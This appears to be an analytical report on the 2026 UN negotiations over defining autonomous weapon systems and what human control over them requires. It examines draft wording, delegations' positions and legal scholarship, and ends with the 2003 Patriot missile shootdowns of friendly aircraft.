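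Several governments wanted the opening sentence to mention death as well. South Korea suggested "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person", and on 31 August the chair added "with lethal force" because some delegations would not accept the paragraph without it. Panama immediately asked what the phrase meant, and whether an autonomous weapon would fall outside the definition if it attacked a civilian who lost a limb but survived. Belgium, which described its earlier acceptance of "lethal" as a major concession, feared that the addition would exclude cyber weapons and weapons built to be less than lethal.

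Japan and Australia thought these fears were misplaced. They read "with lethal force" as describing what the weapon could do, and sub-paragraph (b) as covering how it was used in a particular case. Switzerland proposed the shorter "with force" as a compromise. Norway, Canada, Denmark and Belgium could accept this, though Belgium remarked that every weapon involves force.

The adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", describes an effect instead of a kind of force. Read alone, it seems to require a death, which makes it narrower than "lethal force". The chair's recorded understanding removes that requirement. If "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement, a drone that can kill is still an autonomous weapon while it is destroying an empty truck. The phrase then excludes only systems that cannot kill, such as a device that only jams radios. The supporters of "lethal"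 got their word into the opening sentence without narrowing the definition much, provided that later readers accept the chair's explanation.

### Where the system ends

A modern weapon often depends on equipment elsewhere. For example, an aircraft may detect a vehicle, a computer on the ground may classify it, and a missile launcher in a third place may receive the coordinates. A definition has to specify which of these are part of the weapon system. The rolling text of November 2024 referred to an "integrated combination", and later versions added "functionally". Mexico valued that addition because it made clear that the parts did not have to be physically joined. Israel found the term ambiguous and potentially too broad. The United States suggested a phrase built around "integrative functions" instead, and the chair eventually replaced the term with "operate together".

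The chair told delegations that the new words had the same meaning and avoided a term they understood differently. But they also understood the replacement differently. Israel saw it as a step towards resolving its concern about breadth. South Africa welcomed it because it could cover functions carried out "as a part of a broader set of systems". Denmark found it more precise.

Sari doubts that the meaning stayed the same. Under the older wording, a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to function. A weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the system. "Operating together" describes a looser relationship. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow, so it is not always possible to say in advance which combination is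 the autonomous weapon.

The capability test adds to the difficulty. Sari argues that the definition, read literally, could cover a sensor simply because it is capable of contributing to an attack. The sensor might then need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires for new weapons. That reading goes further than the wording requires, because the combination, not the sensor alone, must be capable of the three functions, and a sensor that never operates with a weapon is not part of such a combination. Even so, the main objection holds, because the adopted wording gives a reviewer no test for deciding which parts of a shared network to examine.

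The same problem affects decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the rolling text's definition would not cover them, which is clearly right when the software only advises a human. Australia went further on 31 August, saying that the text was not meant to capture decision-support systems that supply information to an autonomous weapon. The older wording left some room for that view, but under "operating together", software that passes its ranked list directly to an autonomous weapon looks very much like a component of it.

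### Targets that a person has chosen

The December 2025 version of sub-paragraph (a) contained only an inclusion, under which a weapon could still meet the definition even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. By June 2026 it also had an exclusion. In the wording that delegations debated in the final week, a system is not covered when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". Spain described the two sentences as an agreement between diverging positions.

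The exclusion is needed because armed forces have long used guided missiles that find their own way to a target after launch, and few people regard a missile as autonomous if the crew that fired it chose the ship it will hit. But the phrase "group of targets" is vague. If every tank in a province counts as a group, the exclusion covers most of the weapons the definition is meant to include.

The ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh wanted to replace "specific group" with "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each member. Bangladesh explained that "specific group" might allow a machine to pick individual targets from a broader category. The chair replied that a group of specific targets is just several specific targets, which would make the word "group" unnecessary. Mexico, after consulting its capital, accepted this and proposed deleting the word. The chair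 kept "specific group" to cover a formation that a commander has singled out without listing every vehicle in it.

Norway worked through examples on 1 September. One enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. "That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is a specific group because the tanks are together in space and time, even if nobody has singled out each one. Enemy combatants as such are not a group, since being a combatant is only a trait. Norway also thought three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield would fall outside the exclusion, so a weapon sent after all three would count as autonomous.

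The understanding that the chair recorded on 4 September defines a specific group as one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. If people set only a category or class and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system remains covered. This settles the cases of the convoy and the province full of tanks, and it makes the same distinction as the Pentagon's 2023 directive. It does not clearly settle the case of Norway's three combatants, because the personnel have determined all three but have not identified a formation. Each combatant is probably better read as a specific target.

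Time was a harder problem. A crew might choose a particular truck and launch a weapon that waits a month for it, by which time the truck may be carrying refugees. Ireland argued that the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if the personnel had also determined the circumstances of the attack, and the chair tried adding "and the moment of engagement" to deal with weapons that lie dormant.

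China objected that armies had used passively triggered weapons, such as mines, since the First World War. Their operators can never know the exact moment of engagement in advance. If the exclusion required that knowledge, China said, the definition would include many weapons that are not autonomous. Israel also opposed the addition, arguing that the critical judgement is the choice of target, which the crew has already made. The United States proposed "timing of attack" instead, and the United Kingdom proposed "circumstances of engagement".

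Singapore objected to the verb "determine" because it suggests control. Nobody can determine the circumstances of a future attack, since the weather may change or the enemy may move. Commanders can determine only the circumstances they intend or expect. Singapore suggested that they should "take into account the anticipated circumstances", and South Korea agreed. Brazil rejected this as too weak, because a weapon could then fall outside the definition once someone had named its target, even if the operators could not predict the conditions in which it would strike.

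Both had a point. Singapore's wording matches what a commander can actually do, but it replaces a limit with a duty to think, which is hard to verify. A drafter could avoid this problem by requiring personnel to set a time limit and an area, which they can determine. The understandings the chair read out on the last day cover who must choose the target but not timing, so governments can still argue about the weapon that waits a month for its target, a truck.

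### Six systems under three wordings

The next table applies three wordings to real or typical systems. The first is the December 2025 draft, which had no exclusion for chosen targets. The second is paragraph 25 as adopted, read with the chair's recorded understandings. The third is hypothetical and replaces "is capable of" in the adopted text with India's "designed to". India made its proposal before the phrase about loss of life was added, so no delegation proposed this combination. The entries are this report's readings of the wording, not official rulings.

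| System | December 2025 draft | Paragraph 25 as adopted | Paragraph 25 with "designed to" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sea mine that matches ships to stored signatures | Covered | Covered | Arguable: built to sink ships |
| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Covered | Covered, if its fire can kill | Probably not: built to stop missiles |
| Harpy | Covered | Covered | Arguable: built to destroy radars |
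| SPICE-250, target chosen by planners | Unclear | Not covered for that attack | Not covered for that attack |
| SPICE-250, free to pick targets of a set type | Covered | Covered | Arguable: built to destroy objects |
| Missile that an operator has locked onto a target | Probably not covered | Expressly not covered | Not covered |
| Decision-support system | Not covered | Not covered alone; may be a component | Not covered alone; weaker case as a component |

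The mine in the table listens for passing ships and compares their sounds with stored signatures. A simpler mine, which explodes when a hull touches it, identifies nothing and would fall outside all three wordings. China regards passively triggered weapons as non-autonomous, but the exclusion for chosen targets does not support that view for the more advanced mine, because its crew has chosen a class of ship and the mine determines which ship in that class to sink. China would have to argue that matching a signature is not identification or selection, and that argument would also exclude Harpy from the definition.

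Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a real counterpart of the radar drone. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, searches for radar emissions and compares them with a library of hostile air-defence signals. When it confirms a match, it dives on the source, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. People have decided in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how confident a match must be, but the weapon alone determines which radar it will hit. Harpy falls under both the December text and the adopted text because people have chosen only a class of targets.

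The defence gun shows most clearly why governments argued over "designed to". Its job is to destroy incoming missiles, which have no crew, so a navy could truthfully say that nobody designed it to kill. But a gun that can shoot down a missile can also shoot down a crewed aircraft, so the capability test covers it. At least thirty countries had defensive weapons with supervised autonomous modes by the mid-2010s, so Czechia's concern about such systems was widely relevant. The December version of sub-paragraph (c) explicitly left room to exclude certain types of system later. An explicit exemption for such defences would be more honest than a test of purpose, which would also let the owners of Harpy and of advanced mines argue that their weapons fall outside the definition.

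The adopted text mainly makes the result for the locked missile clearer. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes such "fire and forget" weapons as striking targets that humans have identified. Under the December draft, an owner had to argue that the crew selected the target and that choosing a ship was more than setting "parameters". The exclusion added in 2026 makes that argument unnecessary.

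SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb made by Rafael, needs two rows because its status depends on the mission. In its automatic target recognition mode, it is trained before the strike on what types of target look like, then compares them with what its camera sees. It identifies targets by visible features that are proxies for the legally relevant ones, and it must track the object from detection to impact. The user's policy determines whether it may attack a secondary target. The exclusion applies if planners choose one particular launcher and allow no substitute, but not if they let the bomb search for any launcher of that type.

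The definition's opening sentence covers what a weapon can do, which stays the same from one mission to the next unless someone modifies it, while the exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. A lawyer who reviews SPICE-250 before a government buys it can therefore establish what the bomb can do, but not what people will do before each attack. New Zealand wanted delegations to read the exclusion narrowly, so that it would not exempt systems or uses from otherwise relevant safeguards. On that reading, the bomb is an autonomous weapon when the government tests and buys it, and the exclusion affects only the attacks in which a person actually chose the target. On a looser reading, a government could promise when buying the bomb that its crews would always choose the target, and then treat it as an ordinary bomb for as long as it stayed in service.

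## Saying what human control requires

The definition in paragraph 25 determines which weapons the other rules apply to, but meeting it does not by itself make a weapon unlawful. The most contested of the other rules concerns the people who use these weapons. Delegations accept that humans must play some part in an attack by an autonomous weapon, but they have not agreed how large that part must be. Successive compromises over the wording have left governments more room to decide for themselves.

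### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in a paper criticising British policy on armed robots. It asked governments to require such control over individual attacks, so a general assurance about an army's procedures would not be enough. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the reasoning in a 2016 briefing paper, starting from two premises that few people dispute. The first is that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The second premise is the reason for the word "meaningful". Moyes granted that other adjectives might serve, but preferred "meaningful" partly because it was general, whereas "appropriate" tied the standard to a context.

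The United States had already chosen the word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, the American delegation said that no single level of judgement suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function of one weapon. It also distinguished judgement over the use of force from manual control of the weapon. On this view, people exercise judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, even if nobody steers it afterwards.

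The chair's rolling text combined the two vocabularies. The November 2024 version, as Digital Watch summarises it, prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that the meaning of the phrase was still in dispute a year later. The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 dropped the prohibition and states only that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair had also moved the phrase from the section on existing IHL to the one on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move made the phrase look more like a new duty, which several governments did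 not want.

In the final week the chair reversed the order of the nouns, and the adopted report uses the phrase "control and human judgment". Belgium reminded the session that the previous wording was itself a compromise, because many delegations had started from "meaningful human control". UNODA's published programme lists a side event that week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. In November 2026 the ICRC was still urging states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

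### What the words commit a state to

A government that accepts "meaningful" concedes that some human involvement is too limited to count, whatever the circumstances, while one that accepts "appropriate" concedes only that the right amount varies. "Context-appropriate" adds that something about the situation must justify the amount, and the factors named in the drafts include the operational context and what the complete weapon system is like and can do. Sri Lanka warned that armed forces could invoke the operational context to lower the standard. Canada defended the word because people need to consider the context when deciding which controls an attack requires. A drafter could satisfy both by setting a minimum and letting the context only raise it, but the actual compromise sets no minimum apart from IHL.

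"Judgement" and "control" also mean different things. Judgement is what a person concludes about an attack, and control is the person's ability to make the weapon act on that conclusion. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records Pakistan drawing this distinction between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander might exercise careful judgement by studying maps and intelligence for a day before launching the radar drone. If a convoy of refugees then stops beside the radar, the commander can do nothing about it. A text that requires only judgement does not require the commander to be able to intervene.

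Israel resisted "human judgement and control" as a single concept, partly because readers may take it to mean continuous human control while the weapon operates. Singapore explained that this would be impossible for air defence, because incoming missiles arrive within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene usefully. A second objection, from Israel and Australia, was that IHL contains no separate rule requiring human control. In their view, control is one way of complying with the law, so a text that required it for its own sake would create a new obligation, which a state could breach without breaking any existing rule.

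The ICRC answered the first of these concerns by telling the session that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. An air-defence crew that clears the airspace and switches the gun on for ten minutes has controlled the gun's effects without aiming a shot. The ICRC presented the requirement to control effects as a consequence of existing rules. Australia could accept that and still object to any wording that made particular controls compulsory, so the disagreement about a new obligation remained.

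The chair meant to help by changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", which Israel and the United Kingdom supported and Japan accepted. But in the new order, "human" no longer applies to control. Pakistan thought this wording invited the idea that a machine could control itself. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the same session, Human Rights Watch asked for "human" to go with both words. Two delegations did describe control that was not human. The British delegation said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an armed force needs, and Finland spoke of a weapon's own "self-control", by which it could abort an attack when it was too late for a person to do so.

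The chair tried to restore the link with a sentence saying that humans exercise control "directly or indirectly". Greece accepted that this made the control human. Sri Lanka called "indirectly" a loophole because it could reduce control to programming before a mission, and Nigeria wanted the text to say that indirect control must still be effective. China unexpectedly sided with those who preferred the earlier order. It regarded human control as the core of the provision and judgement as part of it. A government's view of the word "control" therefore does not reliably show how much regulation it wants.

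### Attempts to give control a content

Researchers began trying to define what the phrase requires soon after Article 36 introduced it. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three elements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the action is lawful. And the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must give them effective control over its use. Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Horowitz also compared the idea with weapons that armies already used. They warned against a standard that ordinary munitions would fail, since nobody can recall a shell or an unguided bomb.

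The radar drone could pass this test, even without a way to call it off, if the commander has good intelligence on the area, knows how the drone behaves and has trained with it. But the test depends mostly on the phrase "enough to ensure that the action is lawful", and IHL determines what is lawful. Horowitz and Scharre saw this problem and described one school that treats meaningful human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can obey existing law, and another that treats it as an additional requirement. Eleven years later, Australia and Belgium still disagreed on that question.

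The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the term's vagueness was useful up to a point. Governments could support the principle without committing to one interpretation, and the law of war already relies on open terms such as "excessive" harm. But Crootof warned that some interpretations might undermine the protections the law already gives. A rule that a person must approve every shot, for instance, could lead an army to use a less accurate weapon because it is fired manually. Crootof therefore proposed using distinction, proportionality and precautions as an interpretive floor, so that no reading of "meaningful human control" could weaken them.

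A floor of this kind rules out bad readings of the phrase but leaves open which good one to adopt. It does not settle whether the commander must be able to call off the drone, because the three duties do not settle that. It also suits governments that want the phrase to add nothing to IHL, since a rule that requires no more than the floor still satisfies it.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, adapts a philosophical theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper sets two conditions for human control of machines. Under "tracking", the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on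 those reasons. Under "tracing", the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

Tracking depends on what the system would have done if the facts had been different. If a clinic stood next to the radar, the commander would have a strong reason not to strike, but the drone would dive anyway, so it does not track that reason. A drone that recognised the clinic and turned away would track the reason, even with no operator on the link. Adding an operator who approves everything on the screen would make no difference to tracking. The theory thus supports Finland's point that a machine's own checks can contribute to control. But it still requires people, because tracing fails if no individual understood the system well enough to answer for what it did.

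These conditions explain better than the other accounts why a nominal human presence is worthless, but they are harder to turn into a legal test. An inspector would have to know which reasons count and how the weapon would behave in situations that have not occurred. States that disagree about how much civilian harm is acceptable would also want the system to track different reasons, although a drafter could limit the list to those that IHL recognises.

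The ICRC and SIPRI instead asked which practical limits produce control. Their 2020 report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, groups the measures by whether they apply to the weapon, its environment or its users. Users can limit the weapon's types of target and how long and where it operates, and can require a way to deactivate it. They can choose or shape the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out with barriers and warnings. They can also supervise the weapon and keep the ability to intervene.

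For the radar drone, this means asking whether limits of two hours and four hundred square kilometres are tight enough for this place, whether the profile excludes airport radars, and whether the unit needs a radio link. An officer can answer these questions before a mission, and a court can examine the answers afterwards. The report gives no numbers, because an area that is safe at sea may be reckless in a city. It also treats the measures as a combination, so a tight limit on area can partly make up for weak supervision. The measures in the GGE's drafts are very similar.

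### The measures, draft by draft

The December 2025 text listed five measures, A to E. By July 2026 there were four, in paragraph 36(a) to (d). That paragraph became 38 and then 37 during the final week, and was 36 again when Türkiye commented on the text just before adoption. The table shows the measures in each draft.

| Measure | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | Final week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
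| Chain of command | Includes a human assessment of legal obligations and regard for ethics | Kept | Chair splits it in two |
| Limits on effects | Scale, including target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Kept | Chair drops the number of engagements |
| Mission parameters | System cannot "significantly" change them without human intervention | Only a human can change them | "Substantially", then "material" |
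| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Ability to deactivate or neutralise | United States proposes "to the extent feasible" |
| Perimeter and targets | Defined perimeter; military objects only | Absent | ICRC asks for a limit to military objectives by nature |

The force of the list depends on its opening words. Under the December wording, states "should ensure" control through the measures, "inter alia". Several delegations, including Panama, Belgium and Bangladesh, wanted to make the measures compulsory. Israel wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate". Canada did not see them as cumulative obligations, and Australia could not accept wording that required them in all circumstances. The chair found wording that, as Norway put it approvingly, made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan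 similarly argued that if the group could not make the list mandatory, it should at least not make it optional.

That avoided a breakdown, but it leaves a commander unable to tell whether skipping a measure is a breach. The United States took a better approach. It regarded three measures as always necessary under the IHL rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. People would always have to carry these out, though how thoroughly would depend on what is feasible. They would have to neutralise a weapon or intervene in its operation only where feasible. A drafter who disagrees with how the United States classified particular measures can still use its method, so that commanders know which measures they may never omit.

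**Chain of command.** This measure requires people to operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command. The December version also included "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Israel wanted to keep only the part about command and considered the rest confusing. China objected to "responsible" as subjective but was willing to be flexible. The United States wanted people to assess the anticipated effects, including expected civilian deaths, because in its view international humanitarian law requires an assessment of effects, not of "legal obligation". On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair split the measure into two points, one for its opening and one for the rest.

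**Limits on effects.** The December version required states to ensure that those responsible for using a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects. Stop Killer Robots considers an adequate understanding of those effects key to meaningful human control. During the final week, delegations debated a version under which those responsible "can limit" the effects. The United States, usually the more cautious party, found "can" too weak because being able to limit harm does not satisfy the law if nobody does it. The ICRC defended the list of limits as a minimum, noting that the text set no maximum area or duration, so governments had little reason to complain that the limits were too rigid.

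The chair's deletion of the number of engagements could matter for some weapons, even though "scale of operation" could include it. Denmark welcomed the deletion. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted the reference restored, and Norway explained that a cap forces someone to authorise the weapon again after a set number of attacks. With a gun that can fire all night, that may be the only time a person has to review what has happened so far, though a cap makes no difference for a drone that destroys itself on its first target. China wanted to cut more than the chair had, keeping only the reference to types of targets.

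**Mission parameters** are the limits that people set for a mission, such as its area and targets. The December text said that the system could not "significantly" modify them without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. By the final week, the text required a human to carry out or authorise any substantial change. The chair then replaced "substantially" with "material" because he found the former ambiguous, though "material" is not obviously clearer. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, which would let the system widen its own search area as long as the result was lawful. Belgium noticed that "a human" could be an employee of the manufacturer, and asked for a human who is operating the system. Belgium's version is better because a manufacturer's engineer has no duty to know what is happening on the battlefield.

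**Deactivation.** The December wording called for a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a built-in mechanism, such as self-destruction. A radar drone that blows itself up after two hours would therefore comply even if nobody could stop it during those two hours. The United States objected to "in a timely manner" because IHL sets no abstract time limits. It proposed neutralising a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer serves its military purpose, following the CCW's protocol on mines. It also proposed a separate measure to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, again where feasible. That measure would have addressed the two hours that the December wording left uncovered.

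**Military objectives by nature.** The last measure on the December list was to keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and restrict them to "military objects". It was gone by July. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argued that its removal significantly undermined the text. The paper described the measure as a restriction to military objectives by nature, and asked states to insert those words into paragraph 36.

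The words "by nature" matter because a tank remains a military objective wherever it goes, while a bridge or house that the enemy uses can lose that status. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. A machine looking for that type of bus would not detect the change. The December phrase, "military objects", omitted "by nature", so a government could have read it as covering the bus while the soldiers were aboard. That reading would have added nothing to IHL, which already limits attacks to military objectives.

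The drawback of the narrower restriction is that a commander could not send an autonomous weapon against an ordinary warehouse being used to store ammunition, even in an evacuated town. The commander could still attack it with a weapon aimed at that particular building, because paragraph 25 would not count that weapon as autonomous. Of all the measures, this one would have most helped someone who has to judge an attack before launch, because it removes the targets whose status can change while the weapon is in the air.

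### Before launch, or after the weapon has found its target

Most of the argument over control is about when a person has to make the legal judgement. The ICRC gave one answer in a December 2025 position paper, which Sari summarises and disputes in the Lieber Institute article. The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether their attacks are lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Since nobody intervenes after activation, people can decide this only beforehand. The ICRC treats activation as the start of the attack, and says users must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time during its operation, will be lawful. The limits on targets, duration and area are meant to make this assessment realistic.

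Sari replies that one of the duties cannot be complete by then. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military. Sari divides this duty into gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object the weapon encounters is the one that was classified, a step Sari calls "individuation". The commander of the radar drone can decide beforehand that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets and can approve the stored signal, but cannot confirm that a particular emitter is such a radar because the drone has not found one yet.

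Applying the duty to the particular object has good legal support. The ICRC's 1958 draft rules required attackers to have "duly identified" their objectives, and the Danish, Norwegian and American military manuals also refer to the specific target or person. In the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the appeal judges asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object. Proportionality also supports this, since nobody can weigh the harm to bystanders without knowing where the target is and what surrounds it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), which gives the longer version of the argument, notes that SIPRI researchers left open in 2021 how far in advance people may make these assessments and how long they stay valid.

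Sari also finds a tension within the ICRC's position. The ICRC accepts that a proposed target still needs checking even when objects have been classified in advance, and that attackers should continue gathering information during an attack where feasible. If the attack starts at activation, this checking must happen while the weapon is operating, and in a weapon that selects its own targets, the machine does it. Sari concludes that a ban on delegating any legal determination, taken literally, would therefore make every autonomous weapon unlawful, but the ICRC proposes to ban only some of them.

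The ICRC can reasonably reply that a person can verify every member of a group without knowing which one the weapon will hit. Suppose reconnaissance shows that every source of a certain signal in a stretch of open desert is an enemy radar, that no civilians are near any of them, and that nothing can enter the area within two hours. The commander has then verified whichever radar the drone finds. When the drone matches the signal, it only carries out a decision that a person has already justified, much as a fuse does. If the commander cannot establish all of these facts, the ICRC would say that the attack is unlawful and must be limited to a smaller area or a shorter time. This approach also keeps the duty to verify on a person, because Article 57 addresses those who plan or decide on attacks, and a drone can do neither.

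But few battlefields resemble that desert. Radars move, and civilians move towards and away from them, so a finding that was true at launch may be false ninety minutes later. Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and Norway cited the article's duty of constant care as a reason why a determination before activation will not always be enough. Sari's argument is stronger on this point. The ICRC's method works where the facts stay the same for as long as the weapon operates, which becomes less likely the longer it operates.

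The two positions are closer than they look if the commander may rely on the machine's own checks. Suppose the drone carries a camera that can recognise a clinic, and tests show that the drone reliably breaks off its attack when it detects one. The commander could then judge before launch that every strike the drone completes will be lawful. This would meet the ICRC's demand for a human determination at activation, while the machine would perform part of the verification afterwards, as Sari allows. They disagree about how much the machine may do. Sari thinks that Article 57 does not reserve the implementing steps to people, and that a machine may perform them if its users can foresee how it will do so and account for it afterwards. The ICRC would let a machine perform technical tasks but not determine lawfulness, and weighing civilian lives against a military gain is hard to describe as a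 technical task.

Sari accepts that such weighing is beyond current systems, and describes three ways to design around this limit. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which is slow. It can make the assessment itself, which is beyond the technology. Or it can disengage whenever an attack would raise a question it cannot handle, which makes it less useful militarily because it would have to give up many lawful attacks. Both sides could accept disengagement for an anti-radar drone. People would then exercise their judgement in deciding what makes the drone turn away, and in trusting the tests that show it does.

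Delegations disagreed about the same issue in the final week. The chair's draft said that humans exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL. Pakistan objected that this made the determination sufficient for control. A commander who judged in good faith that the use would comply could launch the weapon and meet the requirement, whatever the weapon did next. Israel objected that the wording might require a human determination for each use. Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Finland and Singapore read this as requiring constant control, and Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return.

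Norway's proposed amendment deals with most of these objections. People would have to judge that using the weapon complies with IHL "in the circumstances of its use", and remain able to act on that judgement, including when changing circumstances require a new assessment. Norway explained that this does not mean constant control. If the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. An air-defence gun firing for ten seconds would need nothing further, while the drone that searches for two hours would need a communications link, a shorter mission or an ability to turn away by itself. This is the best text in the debate because it requires more as the time between the decision and the strike increases.

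The December text's phrase "assessment of legal obligations by a human" also bears on timing. Sari notes that it can mean either that a human must answer for the assessment or that a human must perform all of it. Sari considers only the first reading tenable, since the second would again prohibit every weapon the text is meant to regulate. The American proposal to assess "anticipated effects" avoids the choice, because people can always estimate effects before launch, whether a person or a machine later confirms the target.

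### Readings that governments put on record

Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye gave its reading of the agreed text. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that paragraph 36(d), on mission parameters, does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation".

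Navigation is harmless enough, but self-protection could mean shooting. If the radar drone carried a small gun and fired at soldiers who were aiming at it, it would be attacking people nobody had chosen as targets. On the Turkish reading, this is acceptable if a human authorised self-defence in advance. The measure's wording probably allows that, since the system has changed nothing, so the protection the measure gives depends on how specific the original authorisation was.

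Türkiye's other reservation affects the dispute over verification. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it said that "must" in the report reflects only the obligations a state already has. It added that accepting this wording did not mean recognising customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined. Sari treats the duty to verify targets as customary. A government that disputed this could accept the whole paragraph on control and still deny that Article 57 governs when it must exercise judgement.

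Russia objects less than Israel does to the word "control". Its September statement, which left the form of control to each state, also called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, according to the United Nations transcript. On that reading, a government can endorse human control without accepting any particular limit, which would lead to the differing national interpretations that Austria fears.

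Writing a week before the final session, Sari expected the group to leave the details to states. Sari argued that a shallow definition of context-appropriate judgement and control would be worse than none, because states would build their more detailed rules on it and repeat its mistakes. If the group could not agree on the detail, Sari thought it should leave the concept open. During the session, Ukraine said that leaving the terms undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but that the group should choose it "with our eyes open". Ukraine also opposed removing the few criteria that the draft contained.

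Sari's warning is convincing for abstract terms such as "control". Defining control as real-time supervision would have outlawed ship defences, while defining it as any human decision before launch would have allowed almost everything. The warning is much less convincing for specific measures, such as a limit on area, a cap on engagements or a restriction to targets that are military objectives by nature. These do not depend on a theory of control, and states can revise a bad limit without rethinking the concept. The group left the concept open, as Sari advised, but the drafts also lost some of the specific limits that would have made an open concept safer.

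## Checking whether the human is in control in practice

Whatever wording governments adopt, someone will have to check whether armed forces follow it. Suppose an inspector visits a headquarters where software proposes targets and an officer approves each one. The log shows a name, a time and an approval for every strike, and it would look much the same whether the officer had questioned every proposal or accepted them all without reading. The inspector needs to know whether the officer would have caught a mistake in a proposal, because that determines whether the officer's control over the strike was real or only nominal.

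Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March 2026 the United States proposed replacing "human control" in the treaty language with "good faith human judgement and care". This change would make it harder to check whether the human is in control, because an officer can approve a bad target in good faith.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, provides the best-documented evidence from combat. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

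The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. They made the decision themselves and had time to hold fire instead. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

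But the crew had little reason to doubt the computer, because almost everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to be checking. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault that its aircrew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The system's classification criteria were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than just the ones Iraq was known to have.

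After this accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer coordinating the batteries ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18.

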